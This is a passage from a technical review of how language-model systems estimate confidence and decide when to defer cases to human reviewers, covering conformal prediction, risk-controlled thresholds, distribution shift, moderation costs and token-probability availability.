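Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to reason longer, by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning traces, didn't necessarily improve calibration.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that stated confidence can grow faster than accuracy once reasoning passes a certain length. Their evidence is weak. They used 47 trick questions and tested only Llama 3.1 8B at several reasoning lengths. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was .104 with light reasoning, .050 with medium and .015 with heavy, so it was best calibrated when it reasoned most. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than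 .25 at every length. These results can't both be right for the same answers, because ECE is always at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Another option is to look for uncertainty inside the trace. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of maths questions, points out that improbable tokens in the reasoning may signal an error even when the final answer looks certain. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested a popular score of this kind, which averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. The test used 16 traces from a small reasoning model for each of 500 maths problems.

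Among traces for the same problem, the confidence score separated right from wrong with an AUROC of .585 on competition problems and .625 on school problems. Ranking the traces from shortest to longest gave .715 and .636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. The model's confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point even if nothing has gone wrong.

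These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also come from comparing traces for the same problem, while a review trigger has to compare different problems. Even so, measuring the length of a trace takes no extra work, so a developer should check that any more complicated score does better than length.

### Choosing where to read the confidence

A developer can avoid the distortion by having the model answer directly and using that answer's probability. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much reasoning improves the answers. In tests by Welch and colleagues, the direct answer's probability ranked direct answers better than sampling agreement ranked reasoned ones in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But even with the better ranking, a system can make more errors overall if its direct answers are wrong more often than its reasoned ones.

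The researchers' second measure, which takes both into account, is the chance that the model decides a case without a human and gets it wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Prompted reasoning with sampling agreement did better on this measure for all four models on both MathVista and MMMU-Pro. On Oxford Pets and OK-VQA, direct answers did better for every model except the smallest, Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning and repeated sampling therefore look worthwhile for problems that take several steps, but a system that sorts images or messages may do better with a direct answer, which also takes far less computation.

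Some models judge much less accurately without reasoning. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreed with human preferences on 75.4% of pairs when it reasoned and 33.4% when it didn't. But GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of pairs rose from 88.6% with reasoning to 90.5% without it.

If the system needs the reasoned answer, the probabilities from answering directly can still help, provided that the system looks up the option the model chose after reasoning. Suppose the model gives A a probability of .90 when it answers directly but chooses B after reasoning. The relevant number is then the direct probability of B, which is at most .10, and the disagreement may be a reason to ask a person.

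Chegini and colleagues averaged the label's probability before and after reasoning. Suppose two posts have probabilities of .60 and .80 for "Unsafe" before reasoning, and reasoning raises both to .99. Their averages are about .80 and .90, so they still differ because of their initial probabilities. If reasoning instead lowers the second post's probability to .01, its average is about .41, close enough to .50 for the system to defer.

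The researchers tried this with QwQ-32B on a different task, checking whether a source text supported the answers. On questions about Covid research, again with at most 1% of good answers wrongly flagged, the model caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average of the two. The average takes one reasoning trace and one direct reading, compared with ten traces for the sampling agreement that Welch and colleagues tested.

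## Whether a threshold can limit the errors that humans never see

Wherever a system reads its confidence from, it needs a threshold, and nobody checks the cases above it. A threshold chosen on only 20 labelled questions, as in the tests by Plaut and colleagues, can look good by luck and then let through far more errors than expected. Statistical methods can account for this luck and use a calibration set to put a limit on future errors, even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. The two common kinds of limit apply to different error rates.

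### Asking unless one option remains

Conformal prediction produces a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to option-token probabilities in a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps for the robot, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the system reads the probability of each of the five letters.

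To find the cut-off, the researchers label the right option in a calibration set of N scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability of its right option, so the score is high when the model found the right option improbable. If the acceptable failure rate is ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is this score. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the list.

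With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, k is 341. If the 341st score is .80, the cut is .20. In the running example, A (.675) and B (.225) both reach the cut, so the robot asks. With a cut this low, whether the robot asks depends mainly on whether the second most probable option reaches .20. If the five probabilities were .40, .19, .19, .11 and .11, the robot would act on the first option without asking, although its probability is .40.

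The method assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, so that all orders of the 401 scenarios are equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new score is then equally likely to hold any of the 401 ranks, so the probability that it is no higher than q is at least 341/401, or about 85%. Whenever it is no higher than q, the right option is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

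The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers could have drawn, and an unlucky set may give less. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter setting that would reach the target for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 scenarios, this means setting ε to about .11 to keep the failure rate below .15.

For tasks with several steps, the score for each labelled sequence was the lowest probability that any of its correct options received. The same threshold then applied at every step, so the limit on errors covered the whole task. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

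### What happened in the robot trials

The researchers simulated 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, such as "a few blocks". Of the methods they compared, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. They then had real robots sort food by a person's preferences and handle objects in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. The researchers adjusted that level so both methods chose the right plan equally often.

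| Task and target | Method | Right plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Asked for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| | Total probability | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| | Total probability | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |

The help rates for sorting are per step. KnowNo met the target, but it asked a person for help at least once in 92% of its 50 sorting trials.

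In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that people always give the right answer when asked.

A biased model makes the method less efficient but still keeps errors within the limit. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B, but still met the 85% target for planning in a test without the robot. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

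### Errors among all cases and errors among accepted cases

KnowNo's limit applies to all cases together, including those where a person made the choice. It doesn't directly limit errors among accepted cases, the ones the system decides alone. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases under a 10% limit and accepts 400 of them. The limit allows the right option to be missing from the list in 100 cases. If all 100 are among the accepted ones, 25% of the decisions that nobody checks are wrong. In general,

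error rate among accepted cases ≤ limit over all cases / coverage.

In the kitchen trials, 13% of the plans were wrong and the robot acted alone in 33% of the trials. As many as 39% of its unaided plans could therefore have been wrong. The true figure may be much lower, since the robot probably also failed in some trials where it asked for help but didn't list the right option.

A developer could set a stricter limit of 4% over all cases, which would keep the error rate among accepted cases below 10% if coverage stayed at 40%. But a stricter limit also lowers the cut, which leaves more options on the list and makes the system ask more often. If coverage falls to 20%, the 4% limit again allows errors in 20% of the accepted cases.

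### Limiting the error rate among accepted cases

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) limit this error rate directly. Their models judge which of two replies is better, and a verdict counts as an error if it disagrees with the human preference. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it.

For any threshold, suppose the system accepts n labelled cases and gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate k/n could be low by luck. The method therefore finds the highest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

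P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

The threshold passes if this upper bound is no higher than α. With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 59 accepted cases without an error are enough to show that the true error rate is below 5%, and 299 are enough to show that it is below 1%. If there is one error, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 93 cases instead of 59.

The developer has to label more cases than this, because only accepted ones count. If the threshold accepts 40% of cases, the developer must label about 150 to get 59 accepted ones and about 750 to get 299. A good system may also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting 59 accepted cases right in a row.

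Trying many thresholds also raises the risk that one that breaks the limit will pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this risk as a separate question from how well the confidence score identifies right answers. Jung and colleagues handle it by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They start with a very strict one, such as .999, lower it step by step until one fails, and use the last one that passed. This search can end on a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

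### Simulated annotators and stronger judges

A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate this limit, but it reduces the number of cases the system can accept. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues average the option probabilities from five prompts, each of which simulates one annotator. Each prompt contains five example preferences, and where such data exist, each prompt's examples come from a different human annotator.

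For GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, this raised the AUROC from .642 to .723 and lowered the ECE from .217 to .095. With random labels on the examples, the AUROC was still .705, so most of that gain probably came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. The human labels mattered more on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries, where the AUROC was .731 for the plain probability, .734 with random labels and .755 with real ones.

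If a judge isn't confident enough, the system tries a stronger one before it abstains. It starts with Mistral 7B, then uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own threshold. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs and a δ of .1, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits. The table compares the full method with two simpler ones that use only GPT-4 Turbo. The first treats GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities as calibrated, and the second picks the loosest threshold that meets the target on the labelled pairs, without a binomial bound.

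| Dataset and target agreement | Method | Coverage (%) | Splits meeting the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | Assumed calibration | 89.6 | 42.0 |
| | No binomial bound | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| | Full method | 55.7 | 90.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Assumed calibration | 95.2 | 0.1 |
| | No binomial bound | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| | Full method | 63.2 | 91.0 |

Without the bound, the threshold missed the target about half the time, as one would expect from choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target on one sample. The full method met the target about as often as intended, with similar coverage.

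The coverage figures depend on having stronger judges available. Mistral 7B alone, even without the bound, covered only 5.6% of the TL;DR pairs and none of the Chatbot Arena pairs. A developer whose best model is already making the decision can't count on the same coverage.

### A retest with newer judges

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with newer models, the strongest being GPT-OSS-120B. The method should again have met its target, 85% agreement, in at least 90% of splits. With simulated annotators, one series of three judges reached that rate on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but met the target in only 73.6% of splits on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of replies rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another series did worse on all four datasets.

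Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. Such scores can reduce coverage, because one bad result at a strict threshold ends the search early. But they shouldn't break the limit, because the argument for testing in a fixed order doesn't depend on stricter thresholds having lower error rates.

Chance variation in the test data may explain part of the shortfall. A threshold whose true agreement is exactly the 85% target will miss it in about half of all test samples. But chance can't explain why plain option probabilities never met the target on HH-RLHF, where they accepted 58.6% of the pairs. Because the cause is unclear, a developer should test the finished system on labelled cases that weren't used to choose its thresholds.

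As a remedy, the researchers trained a small neural network to give higher scores to verdicts that people agreed with. It used about 3,000 extra examples per dataset and raised the success rate on HH-RLHF from 46.9% to only 51.6%.

### Searching the web before asking a person

A system can also look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had models judge whether answers to factual questions were true or false. The score is the entropy of the probabilities for "True" and "False", read before the judge writes its explanation. If the entropy is too high, the system searches the web and asks the judge again with the results. If the entropy is still too high, the case goes to a person.

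The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and used half to choose the two thresholds. Another language model produced the labels by comparing the answers with reference answers. The table shows how many verdicts the system accepted when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. The last two columns give the results before and after a correction for trying many pairs of thresholds.

| Dataset | 20% limit, without → with web search (%) | 10% limit, before → after correction (%) | 20% limit, before → after correction (%) |
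|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 → 100 | 63 → 1 | 100 → 93 |
| Natural Questions | 7 → 82 | 2 → 0 | 82 → 5 |
| PopQA | 3 → 100 | 87 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| HotpotQA | 5 → 74 | 4 → 0 | 74 → 30 |

Web search greatly increased coverage at the 20% error limit, partly because it made the judge more accurate. With search results, 88% of the judge's verdicts on PopQA were right, so the system could accept all of them and still meet the limit.

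The main results use whichever pair of thresholds gives the most coverage, and the binomial bound doesn't account for that choice. The observed error rates stayed within the limit on average, but the formal guarantee requires a correction that divides δ by the number of possible pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases, there can be up to a million pairs, and certifying an error rate below 5% could then take 328 accepted cases without an error instead of 59. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is much too conservative, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the coverage one could guarantee is closer to the uncorrected figures. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, as Jung and colleagues do for each judge, is one way to avoid such a large correction.

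### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these limits depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones, though some differences do little harm. Jung and colleagues chose thresholds on replies from one group of chat models and tested them on replies from another group. At every target from 70% to 90% agreement, the method met the target in more than 90% of splits, with somewhat lower coverage.

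Larger changes can push the error rate above the limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two fine-tuned Qwen3 models that choose from numbered options. The researchers set the thresholds using tasks such as sorting news and answering science questions, then changed the topics, the frequency of each class or the list of options. One test used bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents. Nine such changes and three training runs gave 27 tests per model. The table shows how often the error rate among accepted cases exceeded a 10% limit. Coverage and error rates are averages over the nine changes.

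| Model | Rule | Tests over the limit | Coverage (%) | Errors among accepted cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Top-option probability with bound | 15 of 27 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| | Learned score with bound | 5 of 27 | 37.9 | 6.4 |
| | Conformal list with one option | 14 of 27 | 53.6 | 24.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | Top-option probability with bound | 5 of 27 | 55.5 | 7.7 |
| | Learned score with bound | 3 of 27 | 55.8 | 4.8 |
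| | Conformal list with one option | 9 of 27 | 73.8 | 12.1 |

The bounds had 90% confidence, so about three failures in 27 tests would be unsurprising even without any change. The smaller model's top-option probability failed far more often. The learned score also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options. It ranked errors within each test almost exactly as well as the top-option probability, so its advantage probably came from making scores comparable between tasks. A probability of .70 may mean something quite different with 77 options than with two.

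The conformal results also show how the two kinds of limit differ. The larger model's 12.1% error rate at 73.8% coverage amounts to errors on roughly 9% of all cases, which is consistent with a 10% limit over all cases. The same calculation gives about 13% for the smaller model, so the change in the data probably pushed its errors above that limit too.

For some new tasks, no useful threshold exists. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, even among the 5% of decisions with the highest confidence, between 30% and 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong.

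Saeed and colleagues also removed the right option from the list. A threshold on the top-option probability deferred only about 35% of these cases for either model, and the system would have acted on the rest and been wrong every time. An option such as KnowNo's "not listed" gives the model a right answer to choose in such cases, but the calibration set must include some of them to show whether the model chooses it.

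A stricter error limit is safer only if a threshold can meet it. With a 5% limit, certification using only the original tasks usually failed, and the system then deferred every case to humans. With 60 to 350 accepted calibration cases, a threshold needed an observed error rate below about 2–3% to pass. In one run, the search ended when the strictest threshold failed, although looser ones would have passed.

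Changes to the system also matter, including prompt changes like those Kim and Kang tested. Badshah and colleagues write that any change to the task, the judge or the model it evaluates requires recalibration. A vendor that updates a model behind the same interface could therefore invalidate a threshold without the developer noticing. Changes in the web had less effect in their tests. Many search results differed after three months, but the error rates stayed within their limits and coverage changed little.

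### Video questions with missing frames

The input may also contain less information than it did during calibration. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 five-option questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with six. A threshold of .71 on stated confidence still limited errors overall. With fewer frames, the share of answers that met the threshold fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but the error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%.

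The average hid changes that varied by type of question. For questions about what was visible in the video, the system accepted 81 of 100 answers in both conditions, but the errors among them rose from 6 to 11. For questions about the order of events, it accepted fewer answers and made fewer errors among them. These numbers are small, but they show how errors can stay within a limit overall while increasing for one type of question.

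In a separate test, Ortiz asked the model to answer with only a letter and read the option-token probabilities. When the model saw only six frames spread over the whole video, the average top-option probability rose slightly, from .870 to .876. Ortiz sees this as evidence that the model doesn't recognize when information is missing. But accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 81.3%, so most of the missing frames may not have mattered.

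A better test used six frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell to 77.3%, while the average top-option probability fell only from .871 to .861. A threshold on that probability would probably accept almost as many answers as before, and more of them would be wrong. Ortiz suggests monitoring the input directly, for example by counting frames, because the share of cases the model defers may not reveal the problem.

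### Rare cases that do the most harm

A limit on the overall error rate counts every error equally. Suppose a moderation system keeps errors below 5% of accepted posts, and 1% of those posts contain threats of violence. The system could misjudge every threat and use only a fifth of its allowed errors. Exchangeability doesn't prevent this, because the limit applies only to the overall rate.

To certify an error rate below 5% on threats alone, the developer needs 59 accepted threats with no errors. If 1% of accepted posts are threats, finding that many would take about 5,900 accepted posts. The developer could instead collect threats deliberately and choose a separate threshold for them, but the system must detect a possible threat before applying that threshold. If it can't, the safest choice may be a stricter threshold for all posts, which would send many more of them to human review.

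A system that sends only doubtful cases to people gets no new labels for the cases it accepts. People must also check a random sample of accepted cases to find out whether the error rate is still within the limit. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, the developer can again be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted cases is below 5%, at least for the period the sample covers.

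## Whether deferral pays in a working review pipeline

Random checks and deferred cases both take up reviewers' time, so a deferral system has to prevent enough harm to be worth its cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts dollar figures on this trade-off for content moderation. Seven of the nine researchers work at Zefr, which a press report on the company's *Latest News* page describes as an AI brand-protection business. Such a business helps advertisers keep their ads away from harmful content, so Zefr has a commercial interest in moderation that needs few people.

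### Nine models moderating text and video

The text test used 1,680 English passages from a public OpenAI dataset, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each passage-label pair counted as one decision. The video test used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages and covered three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. Nine models judged the videos, and seven of them also judged the passages.

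The models answered with one digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence was inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition didn't settle the case. Because each digit is a single token, the researchers could read its probability directly. The last two options allow a model to assign probability to another answer when neither "yes" nor "no" fits. They also separate two problems that need different responses. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending inconclusive cases to senior reviewers and using those the definition didn't settle to improve the policy.

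The models chose 2 or 3 in fewer than 5% of cases. When they did, the researchers asked again and allowed only "yes" or "no", so that every case had an answer to grade. They kept the original choice as a clue to whether that answer was reliable, and measured how much it helped to predict errors. They did not measure whether the models gave the right reason for being unsure.

### One score from several signals

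The researchers then trained a small model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the top-option probability, the gap between the top two options, the entropy, the answering model's stated confidence, and whether that model had chosen 2 or 3. The small model converts a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability. Training it took about 3,500 labelled decisions for text and 800 for video, compared with the 20 that Plaut and colleagues used to set a threshold.

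The table compares the top-option probability alone with the trained score.

| Model | Text: AUROC | Text: sent to a person (%) | Video: AUROC | Video: sent to a person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .836 → .935 | 38 → 16 | .839 → .887 | 37 → 27 |
| GPT-4o | .903 → .906 | 31 → 17 | .850 → .844 | 23 → 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .911 → .917 | 29 → 24 | .849 → .842 | 28 → 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .817 → .876 | 38 → 25 | .752 → .683 | 31 → 7 |
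| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | .856 → .898 | 28 → 18 | .673 → .694 | 54 → 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .828 → .863 | 33 → 26 | .624 → .664 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | .899 → .921 | 8 → 23 | .740 → .738 | 6 → 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | .747 → .747 | 12 → 15 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | not tested | not tested | .708 → .707 | 8 → 26 |

On text, the trained score ranked errors better for all seven models, by about .04 on average. But GPT-4o mini accounted for more than a third of the total gain, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini gained less than .01 each. The top-option probabilities of those last two models already had AUROCs above .90, which left little room for other signals to help.

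On video, the AUROC clearly rose for three models, barely changed for five and fell by .07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The small model also had far fewer labelled videos to learn from, which may explain some of the difference between text and video.

All the AUROCs may be somewhat too high. Right answers greatly outnumbered wrong ones, so the researchers removed some of the right ones, most at random but others because their signals closely resembled those of a wrong answer. They seem to have done this before setting aside the test cases, which would have made the test easier than real moderation.

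Bachar and colleagues also retrained the small model, leaving out one group of signals at a time. For most models, leaving out the option probabilities raised the cost most. Leaving out stated confidence raised it by roughly 5–15%. Leaving out the two "inconclusive" options had the clearest effect on the two Gemini Flash-Lite models. These results suggest that stated confidence adds something to option probabilities in moderation tasks, although *Instinct vs. Reflection* found almost no gain in ranking from combining the two. The size of each effect depends on how the researchers calculated cost.

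They also tried prompts that asked for reasoning before the digit. The reasoning raised confidence without improving calibration, as one would expect when the digit follows from a written conclusion. They left these runs out of their results and advise against using reasoning in this setting.

### A formula that credits caught errors twice

Let E be the cost of an error that nobody catches and R the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost of a deferral rule as

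cost = E × missed errors + (R − E) × caught errors + R × right answers reviewed

They based R on reviewers' time and pay, and E on the business a company loses when customers leave because of undetected errors. They set R at about 0.64 times E.

The formula counts the benefit of every caught error twice. Its first term adds E for each missed error, so catching an error already lowers the total by E, and its second term then subtracts E again for the same error. A developer could either add up the missed errors and the reviews, or start from the total for never escalating and subtract what each caught error saves, but the formula does both.

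For GPT-4o mini on text, the paper reports a cost of $127 if nobody reviews anything and $38 if the trained score decides which cases people review. The test contained 135 errors, so each missed error costs about $0.94. Each review costs about $0.60, and the trained score sent 148 cases to people, so the reviews alone should cost about $89, more than twice the reported total.

The paper doesn't say how many of the 148 were errors, but we can work it out from the formula:

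38 ≈ 127 + 89 − 2 × .94 × caught errors

This gives about 95 caught errors and 40 missed ones. Counting the cost of each missed error and each review once gives a total of 40 × $0.94 + $89, or about $127. The trained score therefore costs the same as never escalating, instead of saving 70%.

The next table repeats this calculation for the other text models. For each of them, the cost of never escalating is $127. The recalculated figures don't appear in the paper, and they depend on the assumption that its results follow its published formula.

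| Model | Reported cost, top-option probability → trained score ($) | Recalculated cost, top-option probability → trained score ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 138 → 38 | 235 → 127 |
| GPT-4o | 74 → 51 | 183 → 134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69 → 45 | 176 → 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 128 → 77 | 232 → 170 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74 → 41 | 175 → 133 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97 → 69 | 201 → 170 |
| Qwen3-14B | 103 → 56 | 137 → 153 |

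The trained score is still cheaper than the top-option probability for six of the seven models, but neither is cheaper than never escalating. On video, the trained score is also no cheaper than never escalating, costing about $42 to $64 compared with $42.

In an extended version of the paper, Bachar and colleagues give the number of errors in each text test as 150 instead of 135. That would lower the recalculated cost for GPT-4o mini to about $123, a saving of 3%. But 135 fits the other figures better, because it makes an error cost about the same in the text and video tests.

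The extended version also reports how the total cost changes with the price of a review. The threshold is fixed, so the number of reviews stays the same and a higher price can only raise the total. For GPT-4o mini on text, the formula implies totals of about 5, 40 and 79 (in units of E) when a review costs .4, .64 and .9 of an error. The paper reports 78, 38 and 178. The reported total falls before it rises, so these figures don't support the paper's statement that its conclusions hold across that range of prices.

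### When a review pays for itself

If a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviews save money only when more than 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the trained score selected 148 cases, of which about 95, or almost exactly 64%, were errors. The top-option probability selected 339, of which about 103, or 30%, were errors. Even a score that selected all 135 errors and nothing else would reduce the cost only from $127 to about $81.

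The double credit also makes more cases seem worth reviewing. By Chow's rule, the system should defer an answer if its chance of being right is below .36, but with the paper's formula, deferring looks worthwhile below .68. The researchers chose their thresholds to minimize the formula's cost, so they probably sent too many cases to people. A lower threshold might have saved some money with the same trained score.

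The result would be very different if an error cost ten times as much as a review and GPT-4o mini's decisions stayed the same. In units of one review, the total cost would be 1,350 with no escalation, about 660 with escalation based on the top-option probability, and about 550 with escalation based on the trained score. Both signals would cut the cost by at least half, and the top-option probability, which needs no trained model, would achieve most of the trained score's saving.

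A company that counts only lost customers may set the cost of an error too low, because it leaves out harm to people who see a violent post or whose own posts the system wrongly blocks. The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. The August 2025 press report on Zefr's page covers an earlier study by researchers affiliated with the company. The study found that human moderators recognized rule-breaking content better than AI did but cost about 40 times as much. Moderators can still miss errors, and each miss reduces the benefit of review.

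### Letting the model decide when to abstain

A developer could avoid setting a threshold by telling the model how errors and abstentions are scored and letting it decide when to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training in four model families. The models answered short factual questions, and the prompt stated the scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t points, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above t.

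The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than t did. With t at .75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising t from .5 to .9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by .8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

Individual decisions could also be inconsistent. A model that applies the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Yet models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for a single model. The stated threshold might have changed the model's estimate, but its decisions would still be just as hard to control.

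Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold t. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they scored .037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored .46 and .31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising t from .5 to .9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

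In the alternative setup, the model always answered and Moon applied the threshold outside it. Moon used the model's self-judged probability of "True", read from two option letters and averaged over both orders, then fitted a curve on labelled questions to convert this score into a probability of being right. The table compares the results with those from the "I abstain" prompt, and its last column shows the points gained per 100 questions compared with abstaining on all of them.

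| t | Questions answered, prompt → outside threshold (%) | Accuracy of those answers, prompt → outside threshold (%) | Points gained, prompt → outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 7 → 46 | 82 → 71 | 2.5 → 9.2 |
| .75 | 9 → 17 | 84 → 82 | .8 → 1.2 |
| .90 | 8 → 4 | 81 → 89 | −.5 → .1 |

With the outside threshold, the models answered less often as t rose, as the rule requires. It scored clearly better at .50, but the difference at .75 could be due to chance, and the difference at .90 was very small. When Moon compared the two methods on equal numbers of answers, neither was clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. The gain at .50 therefore came mainly from answering many more questions that were worth answering.

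The outside threshold also depended on having enough labelled questions of a suitable kind. When Moon fitted the curve on ordinary trivia and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models scored worse at a threshold of .75 than if they had always abstained. In a separate test with OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, fitting the curve on 100 labelled questions did not beat always abstaining, but fitting it on 200 did. Using the self-judged probability without fitting a curve did much worse than always abstaining.

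Training the model to follow the rule didn't solve the problem either. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of .5 and .9, the model answered 31% of questions at .5 but only 17% at .3, an easier threshold it hadn't seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at .75 from 1% to more than 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored higher at the unseen threshold of .75 than it would have by always abstaining, though Moon tested only one training run.

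These results support keeping the threshold outside the model, where a developer can change it without changing the prompt. GPT-4o's abstentions in the study by Kumaran and colleagues also support this. An "inconclusive" option can still be one useful signal among several, as it was for Bachar and colleagues, as long as the final decision to defer doesn't depend on it alone.

### Which providers return token probabilities

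Applying an outside threshold to option probabilities requires access to them, and papers from 2026 differ on which providers allow it. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service among the interfaces that don't return token probabilities. But Bachar and colleagues obtained probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens from three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The discrepancy probably comes from treating all OpenAI models alike.

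OpenAI's current developer reference, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example, warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quoted an error message saying that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. Others obtained them from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex and 5.4, and the sample requests in the thread switched reasoning off. In one user's tests, requesting probabilities for two or more tokens at each position caused a server error with the last three of these models, although GPT-5.4 later returned probabilities for 20.

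A system that receives only the chosen token's probability can use the raw top-option probability, but it can't renormalize over the options or calculate the entropy or the gap between the top two. It also can't average over option orders if the model's choice changes between them, because averaging requires the probability of the same option in every order.

Token probabilities may be unavailable for newer OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max", with no option to turn reasoning off. If OpenAI still withholds token probabilities whenever a model reasons, developers can't get them from this model. The page doesn't show whether they are available, so developers should test the exact model and interface before designing a system around them.

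Google offered token probabilities for Gemini but has since restricted them, at least for some models. Dong (2025) announced them for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. But according to an error message a user quoted in a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro didn't support them. The same requests had worked until that day.

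In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, reports getting token probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either model in the title. According to a third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, one of Google's newer interfaces has no setting for requesting them. These are users' reports and don't cover Gemini 4, so they can't establish what Google offers for its latest models.

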